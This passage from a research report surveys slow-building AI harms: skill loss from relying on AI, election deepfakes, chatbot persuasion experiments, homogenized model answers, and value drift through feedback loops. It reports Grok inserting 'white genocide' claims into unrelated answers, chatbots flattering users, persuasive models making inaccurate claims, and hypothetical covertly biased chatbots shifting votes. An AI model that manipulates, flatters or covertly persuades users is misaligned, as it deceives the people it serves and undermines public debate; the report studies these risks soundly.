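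Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations monitor these coalitions, and that governments consider a minimum human presence in areas such as the military and critical infrastructure. They also recommend testing whether an organization could restore human decision-making if it had to. This test would reveal dependence on AI that a list of voting members would not show, and an organization could pass it only if it still had people who knew how to do the work.

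## Losing skills through reliance on AI

An organization can take work back from AI only if somebody still knows how to do it. People who do a task with AI get less practice doing it alone, so they may lose the skill or, if they are beginners, never acquire it. Their results can stay good or improve because the tool makes up for what they can't do, so the loss may go unnoticed until the tool fails or becomes unavailable.

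### Why a better tool can leave a bigger gap

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators ready for emergencies. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) turns this idea into an economic model. In the model, an organization has staff who look for errors with the help of an automated checker. As the checker improves, an extra hour of staff practice adds less while the checker is working, so the organization pays for less practice.

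In a numerical example, an organization with a weak checker catches 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works and 75 percent when it first fails. An organization with a much better checker catches 99.3 percent while the checker works but only 21.5 percent when it first fails, because its staff have stopped practising. Both organizations start retraining at once, and within ten periods the gap between them shrinks to 6 percentage points. These figures illustrate the model and do not describe any real organization.

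The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and accept it because doing so lowers their total expected costs, including the cost of errors. So an organization that lets a skill decline hasn't necessarily overlooked a risk. There is more reason to worry if the errors harm someone outside the organization, such as a patient, or if nobody has measured how far the skill has declined.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

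The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

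The 19 doctors were very experienced. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 examinations done without AI. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

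But AI was not the only change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of the searching. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. He suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. A habit of waiting for the machine's cue would probably be easier to fix than a lost ability to recognize adenomas.

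*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study "a contested first signal" and notes that two other measures did not fall significantly. The first, the average number of adenomas found per examination, is weak evidence against a loss of skill because it fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The second, the number of advanced adenomas found, hardly changed.

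With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If the doctors had lost only the ability to work without AI, their assisted results should have been at least as good as before. If the drop was real, either the patients or working conditions had changed, or the doctors had become less attentive even with AI.

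A longer study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients. Adenoma detection without AI held steady, and doctors who had been good at it stayed good. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers suggest that doctors may even have learned from the AI. This study was also observational. Patients examined without AI had more invasive cancers (1.8 percent, compared with 0.7 percent), which the researchers attribute to unmeasured differences between the patients. The two studies do not settle whether AI makes experienced doctors worse.

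### Experiments with beginners

Randomized trials provide clearer evidence about people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a statistically significant difference. The paper gives this as 17 percent, although 4.15 is about 15 percent of 27. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most to supervise an AI programmer. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

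Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who let it write everything averaged 39 percent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny and their members chose their own approach, so keener programmers may have asked better questions.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger trials, with 1,222 participants in total. In the first, people practised fractions with or without AI for about ten minutes. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of them and the control group 74 percent. The AI group also skipped more problems, although wrong answers carried no penalty.

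That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weak participants in the AI group could avoid exclusion by copying answers. A second trial instead excluded people based on a test taken before the practice session, and the gap shrank to 6 points (71 and 77 percent). The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

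Most of the AI users in the second trial said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65 percent of the problems. The 37 people who had AI but said they didn't use it solved 89 percent, well above the control group, which had no AI. Those who chose not to use it were probably more capable or more motivated to begin with, so comparing kinds of user can't show that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

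Ten minutes is too short to lose an established skill. These trials show that people learn less, or try less hard, when AI does their practice for them. AI can also help people learn. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees learned to stitch kidney wounds with a robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They outperformed the control group even when the guidance was turned off. The trainees made every stitch themselves, whereas many of the programmers and people solving fractions had AI do the work for them.

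### Two years of homework

The longest study of students suggests that the losses can grow over time. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months, during which reported AI use rose from almost none to about 80 percent. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and they finished their homework 30 percent faster, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent within six months. Scores in the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18 and 24 percent, and the full drop took about two years to appear.

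Students started using AI at different times, so the researchers compared changes among those who had begun with changes among those who had not. This rules out fixed differences between students and events that affected everyone equally as explanations, but not changes in a student's life that coincide with starting to use AI. For example, a teenager who is losing interest in school might use a chatbot to get the homework over with, and would have done worse in exams anyway.

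According to the education think tank FutureEd, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian et al., 2026) found that the share of word problems students got right in supervised mathematics tests fell from about 80 to 60 percent after the release of ChatGPT. Scores did not decline on graphing problems, which chatbots were less able to do for students. Learning lost in the pandemic should have lowered scores on both types of problem. FutureEd also describes the fall as a 25 percent reduction in the odds of a correct answer, which would take 80 percent down only to 75, so the size of the effect is unclear.

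### Designs that could isolate lost skill

A before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from everything else that changed. Comparing heavy and light users can also mislead. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that clinicians are likely to get more AI support on harder cases, so heavy use may be associated with poor results even if it does no harm.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and one without it, in random order. This would keep differences between doctors from affecting the comparison, but a skill lost in the first period could still be missing in the second. Gan and Gan describe a "stepped-wedge" trial that avoids this problem. Hospitals would introduce AI one after another in random order, and all their doctors would take the same tests without AI from the start. At any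 date, researchers could use the hospitals still waiting for AI to see how doctors perform without exposure to it. If researchers also gave doctors time to readjust after switching the AI off, a quick recovery would suggest a change of habit, and a slow one a loss of skill.

Such trials are expensive, and ordinary data can't replace them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups, and that AI companies' usage records cover far more people but don't show what any of them can do without AI.

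### How well the attenuation features fit

| Attenuation feature | Fit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No datable event | Strong | Skill fades a little at a time |
| No identifiable victim | Strong | A patient can't show that the doctor would have found the growth before AI |
| No one clearly to blame | Partial | Users choose to rely on AI, but companies and employers encourage them |
| Low dread | Partial | Forgetting a procedure is a mild prospect, but losing the ability to think is not |
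| Benefits to those exposed | Strong | Work gets done faster, and homework gets better marks |
| Long delay | Strong | The full loss in entrance exams took about two years |
| No organized group raising the alarm | Partial | Medical societies and education bodies have issued warnings |
| No measured baseline | Partial | Schools hold closed-book exams, but employers seldom test staff without their tools |

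Fifty-six percent of Americans told Anthropic's pollsters that they worried about cognitive dependency, although specialists ranked overreliance 20th of 24 AI risks by severity. The features that predict attenuation did not predict this stated worry. Losing skills matches four of them strongly and four partially, so it should draw little concern.

One likely reason is that people have already lost skills to machines themselves. Anyone who has stopped remembering phone numbers can imagine the same happening with writing or arithmetic. People may also notice that they are learning less, whereas a householder cannot sense radon. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers without AI rated their own learning higher than the AI group did, and they had in fact learned more.

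### Worried people and dependent people

However, the people who worry about depending on AI are often not the ones who depend on it. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that only about one in five of the people worried about cognitive dependency said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about one in three of the unworried. Of all respondents, about 11 percent were worried and would struggle, while about 15 percent would struggle but were not worried. More than half of those who depended on AI were therefore unconcerned about dependency.

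People who worry about losing skills to AI may be acting on that worry rather than ignoring it. Some may depend on AI less because of it, and others may be worried about their children or colleagues rather than themselves. A person who would struggle without AI also hasn't necessarily lost a skill, any more than an office worker who would struggle without email.

Studies of what people do when AI is available give better evidence that they can fail to act on good intentions. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so in a second pilot with stricter warnings. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was no longer available.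 None of these studies measured how worried the participants were, so a gap between concern and behavior is plausible but unproven.

Even people who want to act have no simple test for lost skills like the home kits for radon. They would have to do the work without AI and compare the result with a record from before they used it, which hardly anyone keeps. As with the Ohio homeowners who had already decided to test for radon, practical help might achieve more than another warning.

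### What hospitals, schools and regulators have done

Medical bodies noticed the risk early. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advised caution about deskilling in 2019, before any clinical evidence of it existed. Five weeks after the Polish study appeared in August 2025, the American College of Gastroenterology published a review of it for doctors, Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025). The British Society of Echocardiography included a section on deskilling in its position statement, *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*.

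Practical measures are less advanced. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule regular work or simulation with AI switched off and separately audit doctors' results with and without AI. Another letter in the same issue reports that professional societies are drafting guidelines for training doctors alongside AI, but have little evidence to base them on. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, told Scientific American, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now."

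A World Bank blog post called the Chinese results *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, reached a similar conclusion in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Skill loss is also easier to detect in schools than in hospitals, because closed-book exams already test students without AI. The Chinese researchers could detect the loss because of those exams, whereas a school that had replaced them with coursework would have seen marks go up.

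Exams may also change how people use AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Signs of AI use in their practice were generally associated with slower improvement, except among people linked to elite contests that ban AI. The paper suggests that qualifying for these contests selects people who use AI to add to their practice rather than replace it. If so, the contests don't necessarily cause people to use AI this way.

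The firmest rules for maintaining skills come from industries that automated long before chatbots. Gan and Gan report that US reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and that airline pilots need three takeoffs and landings within 90 days. Plane crashes and reactor accidents happen on a known date, have victims and are widely dreaded, which may explain why regulators in these industries acted. Even there, action has been patchy. The Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots did so. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, but does not specify how those people should stay competent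 once AI does the routine work.

### Skills that people can safely give up

Losing a skill isn't always a harm. Few people regret that calculators have made them slower at mental arithmetic, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that experience with earlier technologies mostly counts against fears of deskilling. Van de Sande and colleagues prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to watch every frame for growths might put more effort into exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. If so, those parts of the examination should improve, which a hospital could check.

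Calculators are a favourable case because they are cheap, almost always right and easy to replace. Reliance is more dangerous if the tool can fail at a critical moment, if it makes mistakes that only a skilled person would notice, or if people need the skill to learn something else. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because children who struggle with them tend to struggle with later mathematics, so a pupil who skips them may find later mathematics harder too.

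The time needed to relearn a skill also matters. Suppose staff lose 10 percent of their ability each period and new training needs four periods to take effect. Gan and Gan calculate that staff must start with 1.372 times the ability they will need, because three periods of decline will reduce it to the required level. Without such a reserve, training that begins when the tool fails will come too late. The delay is more serious in medicine, because a patient on the examination table cannot wait the few weeks that a writer could spend relearning how to draft a letter.

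Not everyone has to keep every skill. A hospital could let most of its doctors rely on AI if enough others stayed in practice to take over, just as most sailors can forget how to navigate by the stars if a few on each ship remember. But each doctor or hospital may assume that somebody else is practising. The rules for reactor operators address this by specifying who has to practise and how often.

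## Damage to shared knowledge and public debate

Damage to a society's shared knowledge is harder to discover than the loss of a skill, because people would have to look for the damage in the same newspapers, websites and conversations that AI may have damaged. People can discover that they have lost a skill by trying to work without AI.

Survey questions usually use the word "misinformation" for this damage, but it covers two kinds of harm. The first consists of distinct events, such as someone publishing a fake video of a politician and someone else exposing it. The second, diffuse epistemic harm, is small damage, spread over very many people, to how individuals or societies form beliefs. AI could cause it by making people's ideas and wording more alike, persuading them in private conversations, filling the sources they consult with machine-written text, or giving them reasons to distrust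 genuine evidence. In Anthropic's polling, 52 percent of Americans said misinformation worried them, and they could have meant either kind.

### What election fakes did in 2024

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was making it worse. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts expected the 2024 US presidential election to be the first "AI election", with large numbers of deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI) and fabricated evidence of fraud.

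Kapoor and Narayanan, who regard AI as a normal technology, compared such warnings with 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024, collected by the magazine WIRED. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they judged whether each use was meant to deceive and estimated what the deceptive ones would have cost to make without AI.

They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, one Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed. The other 39 were deceptive, but a forger could have made similar content without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. Many other forgers did not use AI. One slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her seem to slur her words. The News Literacy Project found that such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated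 content in the US election.

The best-known AI fake of the 2024 US election was a phone call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, and nobody repeated the trick. Two of the main false stories that autumn, about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to two hurricanes, spread without much help from AI.

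Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the small effect to demand. People accept and share stories that fit what they already believe, so a crude fake works about as well as a polished one, and neither persuades many opponents. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a second explanation. It found that political consultants, influencers and other creators tend to use AI openly, or to promote their own side, because deception carries legal and reputational risks.

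The review misses fakes that nobody exposed, because they would not be in WIRED's collection. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which covers a longer period, has 133 entries. Counting fakes also doesn't measure how many votes they changed. Precautions may have prevented some harm too. For example, Google and OpenAI restricted their chatbots from answering questions about the US election in its final stages. Such precautions make it hard to tell afterwards whether people exaggerated the danger or averted it.

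### The 2026 midterms

American political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads. By mid-October, the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 ads made at least partly with AI (Greenwood, 2026, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*). More than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure that they used AI (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

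AI-generated political ads apparently changed few votes. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won the Senate race in Texas. His victory is weak evidence that the ads had little effect, because he might have won by more without the deepfakes. Republicans' heavy losses that year are also weak evidence, because a party can lose for many reasons even if its advertising works.

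Two election cycles have passed without a known case of AI fakes deciding a major American race. Warnings about fakes have so far exceeded the demonstrated harm, so society seems to be amplifying this risk. But demonstrated harm is a rough benchmark, and a single well-timed fake in a close race could change this assessment.

### How persuasive chatbots are in experiments

A chatbot can argue with millions of people separately, and each sees only their own conversation, whereas a fake video has to be public to reach many people. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the claims were out of place. A company that wanted to influence opinion more carefully could have its chatbot favour certain sources and arguments only when the subject came up.

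*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of what such a chatbot could achieve. It involved 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that tried to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. In the average condition, opinions moved 9.4 points further than in a control group.

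Models persuaded people more when told to supply facts and evidence than when told to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. But the models that supplied the most information also tended to be less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent information was no more persuasive.

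The effects of AI persuasion fade with time. One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36 and 42 percent of the initial change. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that an average shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 after five to ten months. The remaining effect was small but detectable, whereas the effect of human persuaders had disappeared.

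The human persuaders in this study included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than they did, but its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Participants were also very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had made things up had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

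Chatbots can affect what people do as well as what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 British adults, conversations with AI made participants more likely to take actions such as signing a real petition with their name and email address.

### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political issue with a chatbot. Outside a study, people may never raise the issue with one. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes.

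The researchers built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For eight weeks, the first group's assistant argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

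Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On whether the government should pay everyone $1,500 a month, the effect was 1 percentage point for stealth persuasion and 21 for the open conversation. The 1-point estimate has a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true shift may have been zero.

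The assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income, even though the researchers had chosen a subject linked to work, money and AI. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered the subject. Its arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier habits gave the assistant more opportunities received more than twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded.

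The stealth group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to recommend it. A company whose assistant argued harder would probably persuade more people, but it would also risk more complaints.

This is the best evidence so far about ordinary use, and it suggests that the earlier experiments greatly overstate the present danger. But it doesn't rule out a greater danger. Velez and colleagues changed only the assistant's written instructions, whereas a company could train a model to be persuasive. They also studied just one issue for eight weeks. And people may come to rely on chatbots for political information more than they do now. Only 8 percent of American adults reported using one for information about the 2026 election, according to Bode and Groome (2026) in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*.

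### How a one-point shift could decide an election unnoticed

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election with two candidates. Without AI, candidate A would beat candidate B by 5,040,000 votes to 4,960,000. If all of A's supporters use a chatbot that is subtly biased towards B, and it changes the vote of one in a hundred, roughly the effect that Velez and colleagues estimated, 50,400 people switch and B wins by 5,010,400 to 4,989,600.

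Nobody in this example could tell from their own experience that the chatbot had mattered. Ninety-nine of every hundred A supporters vote as they would have anyway. The hundredth switches, but can attribute the change to the economy, a debate or a friend's advice, and may be right that these played a part. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, three times the size of the shift. Velez and colleagues compared 2,566 people at the end of their experiment. With the same design, they would have needed about 37,000 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one-point effect.

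The example depends on unlikely assumptions. At least 40,000 people would have to switch to erase A's lead, which would require nearly 80 percent of A's supporters to use a chatbot with the same bias. If a rival chatbot favoured A, the two effects could cancel out. A small shift is as harmless as it looks unless it affects a large share of the population in the same direction and the outcome is close.

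Even so, an outsider could discover the bias without measuring anyone's opinions, because covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues therefore suggest independent audits. Auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions every month and look for changes in its answers, which would cost much less than surveying 37,000 people.

### Are AI answers too alike?

If millions of people ask AI for ideas and receive similar answers, a society could end up with fewer ideas even if every answer is good. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models for this similarity. From a larger collection of real requests with many possible answers, such as writing a description of a phone case, the researchers chose 100 and had each model answer each one 50 times.

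The researchers then used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and calculated how similar the answers were. A score of 1 means that two answers are identical in meaning by this measure. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek in China and OpenAI in the United States used some of the same phrases, such as "with bold, eye-catching".

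Much of this apparent similarity comes from answering the same question. The scores look alarming next to the paper's comparison scores of 0.1 to 0.2, but those came from answers to unrelated requests. Two descriptions of phone cases will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem, whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and half of these pairs scored above about 0.7.

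Some similarity remains after this correction. Between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, while pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison only shows what the scale means and is not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the original paper's most striking test by asking 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 answers, 80.5 percent compared time to a river. Others compared it to a sculptor, a pickpocket or a glacier. Changing the wording of a request reliably made answers more varied, so people who want an unusual metaphor can get one, although the first suggestion will probably be a river.

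Nobody in this dispute has measured how often people would compare time to a river. Writers have done so for centuries, so the models may be no more repetitive than 750 people would be. The evidence shows that AI answers cluster around certain ideas, but neither team tested whether people who use these models come to write or think more alike, which is the harm that matters.

### Machine-written text in shared sources

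Machine-written text can also reach people who never use a chatbot. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Legitimate outlets published some of this material, as Ahmed (2026) describes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The following month the Philadelphia news site Billy Penn investigated whether AI was running several local news websites. According to Deck, one of these sites published stories under the names of at least three journalists who had not written them.

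These cases became news because someone exposed a deception. Most AI text involves no deception, as when a scientist uses a chatbot to polish an abstract or a shop uses one to describe its products. Researchers can estimate the share of AI text in a collection of documents by tracking sudden rises in words that chatbots use unusually often, but this method can't prove that AI wrote a particular document.

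The share is also a poor measure of harm. AI may make a good paper by a non-native English speaker easier to read, and people wrote plenty of nonsense without it. The damage depends on how many false or empty claims get into the sources that other people rely on. Those people increasingly include chatbot users, because many chatbots search the web before answering. Someone who can't change a chatbot's instructions could publish pages for it to find, and Velez and colleagues think biased sources might influence users more than the stealth instructions they tested.

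Errors in routine information are easier to count. In tests that Bode and Groome describe, AI systems accurately answered about 92 to 95 percent of questions about voter eligibility and when, where and how to vote. They were less accurate in Spanish than in English or Chinese. An error rate of 5 to 8 percent is hard to notice from one answer, but it could mean many people are misdirected if chatbots become the usual place to ask.

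### Doubting what is real

Convincing fakes can do harm even when nobody believes them. A politician caught on tape can claim that AI made the recording, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". Kapoor and Narayanan, who think alarm about fakes is mostly misplaced, still count this among the real dangers of AI. Experts told Axios before the midterms that they worried voters would start to doubt what was real (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*). Election officials have a similar fear, since their work depends on people trusting the process.

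People who are unsure whether something is AI-generated may ask a chatbot, but it is unlikely to help them. Popular chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories in tests by the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. However, Ahmed reports that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even ones they had made.

The concern that fakes will make people distrust genuine recordings so far rests mainly on warnings. Greater suspicion is not a harm in itself, so measuring the damage would require showing people both genuine and fake recordings over several years. Suppose people once believed 90 percent of genuine clips and 60 percent of fakes, and now believe 70 percent and 40 percent. They fall for fewer fakes but also reject more genuine clips, and they are no better at telling the two apart. A survey that asked only whether people trust what they see online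 could not distinguish this general suspicion from a change in their ability to spot fakes.

### Comparing fakes with the slower damage

| Attenuation feature | Election fakes | Diffuse epistemic harm |
|---|---|---|
| No datable event | Weak: a fake appears and someone exposes it | Strong: beliefs and writing habits change little by little |
| No identifiable victim | Weak: the fake shows a known politician | Strong: nobody can tell whether AI changed their own mind |
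| No one clearly to blame | Weak: investigators can sometimes trace the maker | Partial: companies build the models, but millions of people use and republish the text |
| Low dread | Weak: a stolen election is frightening | Partial: secret manipulation is frightening, but repetitive prose is not |
| Benefits to those exposed | Weak: most voters gain little | Strong: users get quick answers and help with writing |
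| Long delay | Weak: a fake does its work within days | Strong: a loss of variety or trust could take years |
| No organized group raising the alarm | Weak: campaigns, officials and fact-checkers all watch for fakes | Partial: researchers study the harm, but few people campaign about it |
| No measured baseline | Partial: lists count known fakes but not their effects | Strong: nobody knows how varied human answers would be |

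The features correctly predict that fakes would attract warnings. They also predict a weak response to diffuse epistemic harm, but this is harder to check. The expert panel that Saeri and colleagues surveyed put false information among the five most severe AI risks, so experts are not ignoring the wider problem. A weak response might also be roughly right, since the measured effect of stealth persuasion is tiny, the evidence on similar answers is disputed, and there is no good benchmark estimate for distrust of genuine recordings.

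Alarm about fakes probably draws attention to distrust, one of the slower harms. Every fake that makes the news reminds people that recordings can be faked, and gives a journalist like Walker an occasion to write about distrust. But the same publicity may also deepen distrust, by giving people more reasons to dismiss genuine videos.

This attention does much less to address private persuasion and the loss of variety. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that alarm about AI "might be comforting" because it turns a broad problem with public information into a single problem with a single solution. The usual solutions to fakes are labels and detection software. Labelling a video does not make chatbots' answers more varied, and the evidence that Hackenburg and colleagues cite in their 2026 study indicates that labelling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive.

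In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about AI catastrophe did not make people worry less about slower harms, so fear of fakes may not either. If it does divert attention from those harms, it is more likely to affect coverage and action than individual worry. Failed predictions could also make people sceptical. A voter who has seen two predictions that AI would wreck an election fail has some reason to ignore the next warning, even if it is about a different harm.

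## Slow drift in the values of AI systems and of people

Value drift is a slow, unintended change in values, and it can happen in an AI system or in the people who use it. An AI system's values here are the priorities that its behavior reflects, such as how far it sacrifices honesty to please a user. Using AI may also change what people care about, as well as what they believe. For example, someone who asks a flattering chatbot about every quarrel may gradually care less about being fair to the other side.

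The two kinds of drift can reinforce each other, even if neither companies nor users want this to happen. Companies train language models on human writing and then adjust them using ratings of their answers. Users accustomed to flattery may give frank answers lower ratings, which would train the next model to flatter them more. People also write posts and essays with AI's help, and later models learn from that text.

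### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that evidence can hardly dislodge. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean a state in which one set of ideas, values or beliefs becomes and stays dominant while the alternatives fade.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and a group of people all try to estimate the same number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements and hears the AI's estimate. People treat that estimate as independent evidence, but the AI bases it partly on their estimates, so they count their own opinions twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence and passes it back to them.

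The outcome depends on the number of people, the weight the AI gives each person's estimate, and the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. If the product of the three numbers is greater than 1, the group is certain to miss the right answer. Otherwise it eventually reaches the right answer. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4, so confidence quadruples each time it passes through the AI and back. Fresh measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so they soon become too weak to correct an early error.

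Weights just above 0.1 would be enough to lock in 100 people, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. If the AI gave each of the 100 people a weight of one hundredth, so that its confidence reflected the average of theirs rather than the sum, lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than they trusted themselves. Nobody has measured these weights for real chatbots. The model also assumes that a correct answer exists and that people can keep measuring it, so it applies to values only by analogy.

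The researchers also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an "authority" that summarized the group's opinions and repeated the summary to everyone. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, opinions converged near one extreme. This is weak evidence about human beings because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and 100 copies of one model probably agree more readily than 100 people would.

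Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed a year of conversations by 167,062 people on a website that gave access to ChatGPT's models, and measured the variety of users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend also turned downward on each of three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt turn suggests that the new version caused it. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures showed less variety after such switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

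Even if new versions did make messages less varied, people's values may not have changed. A new version is better at some tasks than the old one, so users may start asking for different things. If a trend changes on the day of a switch, it is easier to explain by a change in habits than by a change in values, which would presumably take longer. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they are not certain why the drops occurred.

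### GPT-4o in April 2025

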